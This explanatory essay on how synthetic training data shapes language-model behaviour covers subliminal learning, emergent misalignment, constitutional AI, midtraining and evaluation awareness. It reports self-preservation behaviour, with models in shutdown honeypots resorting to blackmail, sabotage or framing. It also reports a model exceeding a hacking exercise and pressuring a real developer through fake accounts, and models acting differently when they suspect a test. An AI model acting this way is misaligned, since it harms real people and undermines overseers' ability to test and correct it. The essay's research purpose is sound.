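3. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, trains on those numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, collect 100 answers to each, and count the answers that contain "cat".

The share of such answers rose from 9.5% to 39.0% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. The share for eagles rose from 4.7% to 71.9% under the best settings. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but much less consistently in open models.

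Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect in *From Data to Behavior*. They used training data that people and language models had screened for any link to the target. After training on it, one model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader in 98.4% of answers, up from 9.4%.

Cloud and colleagues' theory is that the transfer depends on a shared starting model. Suppose a small shift δ in the teacher's weights gives it the trait. The same shift slightly changes the numbers it writes, by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A student that starts from the same original weights and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, under squared error and with step size η, moves by

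step = η JᵀJδ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is δ · step = η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. So copying the numbers never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. The formula doesn't guarantee that the trait gets stronger, and it doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights.

Very few of the numbers carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different things. When the student's training skipped those places, most of the transfer disappeared. The same paper notes that these experiments do not show whether a student that answers "owl" has acquired the teacher's liking for owls or has only become more likely to mention them.

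### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA freezes the original weights W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues varied the rank, trained all the weights without LoRA, and changed the system prompt between training and testing. The table shows how often students named cats after training with Qwen's default prompt on numbers from a cat-loving teacher.

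| System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| None | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The preference peaked at a middle rank and vanished when all the weights were trained. It also largely vanished when the test used a different prompt. Llama 3.1 showed almost no effect at any rank.

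However, at higher ranks the effect appeared for animals such as eagles and wolves, for which Cloud and colleagues had not found it in open models. Even when the text of the training prompt was moved to the user's message, students trained for owls named them in up to 57.9% of answers, compared with 1.3% before training. Nief and colleagues could not study the OpenAI models, where the effect had been most consistent, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

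The paper's title turned out to be too strong. In October 2026 Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect without LoRA by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small model. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. For each pairing they counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did. (The controls had trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.)

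| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

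Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting model, but it is far stronger with one. These models are small and have no chat training, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A program that counts numbers could flag such a dataset as unusual, but no one could tell from the counts that it will make a model prefer elephants.

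In another version of the experiment, the student wrote the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word. The preference still passed to the student, even though the teacher had written nothing that a reviewer could read. The LoRA dispute is about how often subliminal learning happens. When it does happen, reading the data doesn't help, so the expert view clearly fails in those cases.

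### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models on code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. A reviewer who saw only the code could not have told the two datasets apart.

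Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers for Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. These rates are hard to compare across studies because, according to evidence cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

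*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) used training data with no harmful content, unlike a dataset of bad advice, which any sensible reader would reject. The study trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the most wrong mathematics, over 60% were, and the model's general ability barely changed.

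A mathematician would have caught those errors, so this result is much stronger evidence against filters that look only for harm than against expert review. But the mathematician might have considered the errors harmless, especially since Self-Instruct improved GPT-3 with data that was nearly half flawed. The Self-Instruct tests measured how well the model followed requests, so they would not have shown a change of this kind.

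A second experiment used data that would be harder for reviewers to judge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues invented a false outcome for each of 12 recent news events and had a model write two sets of training examples per event. For one set, they told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training, so both sets asserted the same false claim without any explicitly harmful content. Training on the second set produced less misalignment than training on the first for 11 of the 12 events.

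They explain this by what the model represents internally after training, which they measured with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and scores how strongly the model represents a statement as true. All the trained models asserted the false outcomes, but those whose activations still favoured the true outcome were the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 across the events for the first kind of data. If this explanation is right, even a correct update could cause harm when it contradicts what a model learned earlier, though this is an extrapolation because the experiment tested only false updates.

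### Learning a claim from documents that deny it

Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn claims even from documents that warn that the claims are false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried a different kind of warning, given to the model after training.

In one study, researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The trained model then used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended it when another model argued against it. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, and should answer from first principles, made it only slightly less likely to repeat the claim. The model gave up claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law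 of gravity, much more easily.

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents mattered. Making them more consistent with the false story, or having them state the claim more directly, helped a great deal. Making them more realistic helped much less, even though the originals contained obvious giveaways such as "[Name Here]". Attributing the claim to well-known institutions made no clear difference. Reviewers rating these documents for realism or source credibility would have been judging features that had little effect on what the model learned.

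### Predicting the effect without relying on a reader

Some methods look at how a model processes the data instead of how the data reads. One uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector v is a direction in a model's activations that goes with a trait such as dishonesty. To check a dataset, one runs it through the model before training, averages the activations, and measures how far the average lies along v. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared each false dataset with a matching true one:

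score = (average activation on false data − average activation on true data) · v / ‖v‖

The false datasets scored higher for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. GPT-4o, asked to judge whether content was harmful, had flagged at most 1.2% of the examples in any of them. But it and a safety classifier each flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A judge asked to check facts might have flagged more of the false examples.

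The persona vectors showed that the data was false, but not how much misalignment it would cause. The two ways of presenting the same false outcome got similar scores, even though one caused more misalignment. The method also needed a matching true dataset, and a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the data won't have one.

Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge found nothing suspicious in the dataset. Wang and colleagues tried to simulate training on it by averaging the model's activations over the dataset and adding a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

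| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions were good for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York City. The figure for New York City also fell sharply, to 0.8%, after training on ordinary comparison data, so something about the training itself probably caused the fall. The good predictions may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result.

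The broadest test is a benchmark of over 5,000 questions in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a named fault, such as deception or flattery. Frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.65 after reading 100 of the training examples, though newer models may do better.

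Chen and colleagues did much better, with an AUROC of 0.801, by combining four signals in a simple statistical model:

- how often the fault had appeared in earlier training runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes a model towards that fault
- how strongly it pushes towards whichever fault it encourages most
- how often the model shows the fault before training

The second and third signals come from a language model that searches the dataset and writes a report on its flaws. Reading the data was therefore useful once Chen and colleagues combined it with a record of how earlier training runs had turned out, which supports the combined view. But a reader could in principle find the flaws in their datasets, unlike those in lists of numbers. When they used the forecasts to filter real training data, models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations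 was unclear.

Attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a model's behaviour. When Paulo and colleagues used one on the career-advice data, removing the 20% of examples with the highest estimated influence lowered misalignment from 45% to about 40%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it, and removing the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) had mixed results with number sequences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*. In one model, the best method found the examples behind a preference for dogs but was much less successful for elephants. Both studies had to train a model with the unwanted behaviour first, then specify which behaviour to trace.

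### Knowing what to test for

In most of these results, inspecting the data did not reveal the changes, but downstream tests did. However, the researchers knew what to look for. A developer who trained a student on number sequences would naturally test it on number sequences, and might never ask about its favourite animal. Even testing for the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also take on related traits.

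Whether a question reveals a learned trait can also depend on the context in which it is asked. The student that named cats in 39% of answers under its training prompt did so in 1% under a ChatGPT prompt. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe similar findings for emergent misalignment, which can disappear from general tests after further harmless training but still appear on prompts that resemble the original data. Developers therefore need to test a model under the prompts it will receive in use, including any that resemble its training data.

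Interpretability tools can suggest what to test. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference data, which pairs a better response with a worse one to teach a model to favour the better one. Their software breaks a model's activations into features that people can name, and lists those that most often separate preferred responses from rejected ones. It helped them discover that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to talk out of its safety rules. People still had to decide which of the listed features were worrying and run a test to confirm the damage.

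Developers can also examine the generator. If it has an unwanted trait, its data may pass that trait on even when reviewers have approved every example. Tang's results suggest that using a generator unrelated to the downstream model would reduce this risk, though not remove it. Developers can also train a second copy of the downstream model on similar data from a generator without the trait, then compare the two copies on a wide range of questions. This can reveal a change nobody predicted, but only if at least one of the questions elicits it.

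## How synthetic data written from a constitution has been tested

Not knowing what to test for is an especially serious problem with alignment data, which developers use to teach a model to behave well. They want good behaviour even in situations nobody foresaw, so tests of foreseen situations can't fully settle whether the data worked. Much alignment data now comes from a constitution, a written statement of how an AI model should behave. A language model writes examples from the constitution or grades them against it.

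A constitution gives reviewers a definite standard for checking examples. On the expert view, data that follows the constitution more closely should train better-behaved models. On the downstream view, only the trained model's behaviour can show whether the data was good, however well it reads. On the combined view, checking examples against the constitution should improve them, but a test has to show whether the improvement carries over to the model's behaviour in new situations.

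### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the method in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Their constitution was a short list of principles, 16 for each of the method's two stages, which they chose in an ad hoc way for research. The first four steps below make up the first stage:

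1. The model answers a request designed to draw out something harmful, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its own answer in the light of one principle, drawn at random.
3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the fault. It goes through the criticism and rewriting four times for each request, with a new random draw each time.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests and the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers.
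5. The new model writes two answers to each request, and another model judges which is less harmful according to a random principle.
6. The researchers train a preference model, which scores answers, on these judgments and on human judgments of helpfulness. They then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant give answers that score well.

The fifth step produced 182,831 comparisons, and no person labelled any of them for harm.

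Bai and colleagues read some of the largest model's criticisms and found that they were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The rewritten answers were still generally less harmful than the originals, and large models produced about equally good results when they rewrote their answers without criticizing them first. The criticisms never entered the training set, so a reviewer should have judged the rewritten answers instead. Rejecting the pipeline because of its faulty criticisms would have discarded useful data.

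Crowd workers compared the finished models by conversing with them and choosing between two models' answers at every turn. The researchers turned 8,135 choices about harmlessness and 10,274 about helpfulness into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The model that had been through both stages was significantly more harmless than one trained on human judgments of harm, which in turn was more harmless than the model that had been through only the first stage.

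The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. The crowd workers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, if both were equally harmless. The workers who had earlier judged harm had no such instruction and often rewarded dodging. The older model was trained on those earlier judgments, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the change in instructions probably lowered its rating.

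They also found that too much reinforcement learning made the model harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or led it to add stock reassurances to most of its replies. A preference model can score such answers highly, but a person who reads a few dozen will notice the pattern. People were reviewing the downstream model's output rather than its training data.

### Right actions and weak reasons

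By 2025 Anthropic was testing its models in more demanding situations, where the model works as an agent with access to tools such as email. In one test, the model receives information that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes responded with blackmail. Tests like this are called honeypots because they are designed to draw out harmful behavior.

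Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to fix this with synthetic data. They measured the misalignment rate, the share of test runs in which the model takes the harmful action, averaged over three honeypots: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

Their first attempt was to train on situations much like the test. Claude wrote scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A language model then checked the transcripts and kept about 10,000 in which the assistant had not used the unethical method. Training on these lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%. Choosing transcripts by preference-model score worked even less well.

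For the second attempt, the researchers changed the reasons the assistant gave by adding extra instructions while it wrote its responses. The best instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts with the right action. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%.

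A reviewer who checked only the assistant's actions would have given both sets of transcripts full marks, but the reasoning in them differs. In one transcript from the first set, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing vessels has the chance to sabotage a competing AI system. It spends most of its response on why the competitor is dangerous and how much is at stake, then declines in two sentences. In one from the second set, an assistant that could falsify performance data goes through its obligations one by one, calls the performance measure unfair, and decides to object through proper channels.

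| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, filtered for the right action (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with better reasoning (about 29M tokens) | about 3% |
| The same method with more data (about 85M tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas (3M tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without improving the users' questions | 2% |
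| Advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

(A token is a word or word fragment. The 1% for advice follows from the ratios that Kutasov and colleagues report, although their introduction gives the rate as zero.)

### Advice instead of imitation

The advice data is quite different from the test. The user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma, and the AI has no tools and nothing at stake. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and attackers are exploiting the wait for approval. Claude declines to name a number, explains why the decision belongs to the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

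To produce these conversations, Claude wrote a user's question about a hard problem, improved the question, and drafted an answer. It then reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Skipping the final rewrite raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%, nearly as high as with no added data. Skipping the step that improved the questions raised it to only 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

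The final rewrite is a form of review, since a reader compares each answer with a written standard and corrects it. In this respect, the result strongly supports the expert view. But the reader was Claude, and the study did not test whether people could have done the same job or predicted which dataset would work. The rewrite may have changed the answers' length, tone or level of detail as well as their reasons. Kutasov and colleagues believe the reasons matter most, and the scenario results fit that explanation, but neither experiment changed only the reasons.

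A reviewer screening the data for harmful content could also easily have deleted useful material. One instruction the researchers tried told the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training reduced misalignment more when they left this instruction in the prompts, ahead of well-behaved responses. This makes sense because the model learns to behave well even under pressure to behave badly.

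### A test too close to the training data

Models trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios and on 3 million tokens of advice did equally well on the honeypots. But on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either size of scenario set. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios did not reduce misalignment on this kind of held-out audit.

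A developer who relied on the honeypots would therefore have seen the rate fall from 22% to 1% and concluded that the scenario data had fixed the problem, when it had mostly taught the model to handle that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the symptom that revealed the problem. A medical classifier tested only at the hospital that supplied its training scans poses the same risk.

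Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on synthetic honeypots, and it reached a blackmail rate near zero. However, it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the experimental models provide a cleaner comparison.

The advice data was also partly dependent on the honeypots. The researchers first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also tested many versions of their datasets on the same three honeypots, so some of the fall to 1% may come from choosing the version that happened to do best. That choice is less likely to explain the better audit score.

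Variety in the training data also helped. In another experiment, the researchers added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the assistant never needed to ordinary conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included these conversations improved honeypot results slightly but significantly faster, even though someone reviewing a single conversation would see no reason for the unused tools.

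### Stories and documents about a well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. They suggest that when it had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people. One piece of evidence for this is that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

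If that explanation is right, changing what the model reads about AI should change how it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) made the same argument about pretraining, that text describing AIs behaving well or badly can lead models to behave the same way. Kutasov and colleagues tested the idea with midtraining, which is further training on documents after pretraining and before the model learns to be an assistant. They had a model write blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it. None of the stories targeted the honeypots. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

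In the document pipeline, Claude drafted each document, a second copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote it, and an automated scoring step removed any that still conflicted with the constitution. The instructions asked for realistic documents but deliberately gave up some realism for correctness by prohibiting dates, named experts and links, because invented facts could teach the model to make things up.

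Kutasov and colleagues found that the models that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference remained in Opus 4.5, and even in models whose training included good answers about values.

### The same examples, two different values

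A reader may be unable to tell what a set of examples will teach a model, because that depends on what the model has already been trained on. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of a small Llama model on synthetic documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other's as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant states these preferences.

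After the same fine-tuning, the first copy's answers favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second copy's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. An expert could not have predicted either result from the conversations about cheese alone, but probably could have after also reading the earlier documents.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to honeypots in which an email agent learns that its company may replace it. They wrote a constitution about self-preservation, had a model write documents discussing it, and trained on those documents before fine-tuning on simple conversations that demonstrated good behaviour. For comparison, they skipped midtraining for other copies and fine-tuned them on conversations that included the assistant's step-by-step reasoning.

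| Model | No alignment training | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to these results, but the advantage of combining them depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero with or without midtraining. The honeypots were then too easy to show a difference between the methods, and Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed.

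They also used midtraining to compare ways of writing a constitution. All the versions had the same five rules. One contained only those rules. Another added explanations of the values behind them, and a third, equally long, added more detailed rules instead. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. This appeared in 20% of Qwen2.5's responses with bare rules, 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations. These results support the claim in *Teaching Claude Why* that reasons help, but give less support to the idea that rules don't help.

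### Two per cent of conflicting examples

Midtraining looks much less dependable in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. The dispatcher can follow the Charter, a set of rules that gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest recent runs and never mentions cost, or choose the cheapest crew.

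The researchers midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. They midtrained another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples favoured neither motive. They tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices, then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the opposite motive.

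| Midtraining | Choices that matched it, no conflicting examples | With 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The drop is partly understandable, because choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples in the altered set, while following the Charter fits only 98% of them. Price is therefore the better single rule for that data. But both midtrained motives also weakened when the researchers used a set that neither rule fully fitted, in which 10% of examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Real fine-tuning data will usually contain some mistakes, so a method that needs error-free data is hard to rely on.

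A random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 164 examples, as with the impossible tumours in the supplier's scans. But to recognise it, a reviewer would have to apply the Charter to every crew on the list and see that the assistant chose the wrong one. A program could do this easily, because the Charter always gives exactly one answer. Finding conflicts with a constitution that asks for honesty and good judgment requires a capable reader, because such a constitution doesn't always give a single answer.

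The usual downstream tests also did not detect the problem. When Baines and colleagues questioned the two Charter-trained models in conversation, both knew the rules about equally well, endorsed them about equally often and claimed to prefer rules to profit. Only the dispatching decisions showed that one of them had largely stopped following the rules. In Kutasov's experiments, knowing the constitution and behaving well went together, but the dispatching results show that later training can change a model's behavior while leaving its knowledge of the rules intact. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor substitute for testing it in cases where those values conflict with another goal.

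The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. With them, it chose the Charter's crew much less often as that crew became more expensive, whereas without them the price difference had little effect. Testing only small price differences would have made the model look more principled than it was.

### Rules that the examples leave out

Developers hope that midtraining will teach behaviour they cannot demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that always followed the Charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. The models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully, even without midtraining. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19% of the time without midtraining and 53% of the time with it. The smaller Gemma-3-27B improved less, from 26% to 37%.

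That is a real improvement, but the model still breaks the undemonstrated rules about half the time or more. Much of the benefit came from midtraining documents that described dispatchers applying the two clauses in specific cases. When the researchers replaced these with general descriptions of the same length, the benefit shrank in both models.

A second experiment used "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The fine-tuning data demonstrated four of the rules. As fine-tuning continued, models of every size followed those four more often and the other four less often.

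The effect also depended on the type of later training. In another model, Gemma-4-26B, midtraining on the Charter raised rule-following by 34% after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on an ambiguous task without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often used the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

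Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the dispatching result, because the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas the dispatching task rewarded answers that fitted either motive. According to Baines and colleagues, a team at OpenAI also found in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and that midtraining brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

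Most conditions in these experiments had a single training run, the dispatching task was simple, and the general instruction training was much shorter than a commercial model would receive. Baines and colleagues also warn that their methods, which they based on public information, probably don't match current practice at the leading AI companies. Their results are therefore good evidence that midtraining can fail, but weaker evidence about how often it fails in models like Claude.

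### When the model suspects a test

Even a well-designed downstream test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Language models can often detect a test, unlike classifiers that read scans.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Earlier that year, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than previous models.

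A simple formula shows why this matters. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a the misalignment rate in those runs, and b the rate in the others:

measured rate = s · a + (1 − s) · b

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of runs (s = 0.96) and never misbehaves in those runs. If the measured rate of misbehavior is 1%, all of it comes from the other 4% of runs, so b is 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. A model with a nearly perfect score could therefore misbehave in a quarter of the situations it takes to be real. More runs would help measure very rare failures, but they would not correct this error, because it doesn't come from a small sample.

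That is a worst case, since a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its constitution. Estimating how much suspicion matters requires knowing how often it changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, partly addresses this. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating the situation as a test. A judge model then scored whether this had shaped a concrete choice, and found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

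But cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks the card gives little or no estimate of whether choices change for better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can work out how far to adjust the audit results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that such awareness was more common than the company believed.

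Giving the model several versions of the same scenario, some more convincing than others, would show whether misbehaviour rises as suspicion falls. Comparing runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't would not be enough, because they may involve different scenarios. People who know the setting could help by pointing out what makes a scenario look staged. Unlike SynthSeg's training images, a test that the model might recognise needs to be realistic.

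Evaluators often learn of a model's suspicion from its written reasoning, which may become less useful for this purpose. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In summer 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

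In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

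Newer models behaved better in the investigations that followed, but good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

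## Rare and safety-critical cases

When developers turn to synthetic data because real cases are scarce, they also have few real cases to test it with. The case for expert judgment should be strongest here, because a radiologist can judge a scan without a large test set. According to the downstream view, testing on even a few real cases is a better guide than an expert's opinion of the training data. If the combined view is right, small tests will reveal large gains, but experts will have to catch errors that the tests are too small to show.

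### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital finds 30 new tumour scans for testing. The old classifier flags 21 of them (70%), and a classifier trained with synthetic scans flags 24 (80%). The 95% Wilson interval, a range for the true rate that works well with small samples, is about 52% to 83% for the old classifier and 63% to 90% for the new one. The two classifiers could easily be equally good, or the old one could be better.

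If each classifier is tested on different patients, the number of tumours needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true sensitivities, 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive result to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 70% from one of 80% takes about 290 tumours per classifier, or 580 in all.

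Testing both classifiers on the same patients is much more efficient, because only the tumours on which they disagree help to separate them. If they disagree on a share s of tumours and their sensitivities differ by d, the total needed is about

n = [1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²)]² / d²

If the new classifier alone finds 15% of tumours and the old one alone finds 5%, then s is 0.20, d is 0.10 and n is about 155, so 30 patients are too few. At best, the new classifier found three extra tumours and missed none that the old one found, but three disagreements would all favour the same classifier by chance a quarter of the time. Even if it missed none, it would have to find six extra tumours to reach the usual 5% threshold.

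Safety claims often rest on seeing no failures. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). A system that passes 300 trials could therefore still fail about 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must be independent, so 300 frames from one drive do not count as 300 trials.

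### How generators lose rare cases

A generator can easily miss a rare type of case because its training data may contain no examples of it. If a type makes up 0.1% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The hospital's 40 scans have a 45% chance of missing a variant that makes up 2% of these tumours.

The losses build up when each generator learns from the output of the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. A model first loses rare cases, and later its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They show that this happens even to a generator that exactly copies the frequencies in its training sample. If each generation trains on 1,000 examples from the one before, the 0.1% type has about a 73% chance of disappearing within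 five generations. Its chance of disappearing eventually is 99.9%, because the process ends only when one type is left, and each type's chance of being that one equals its original frequency.

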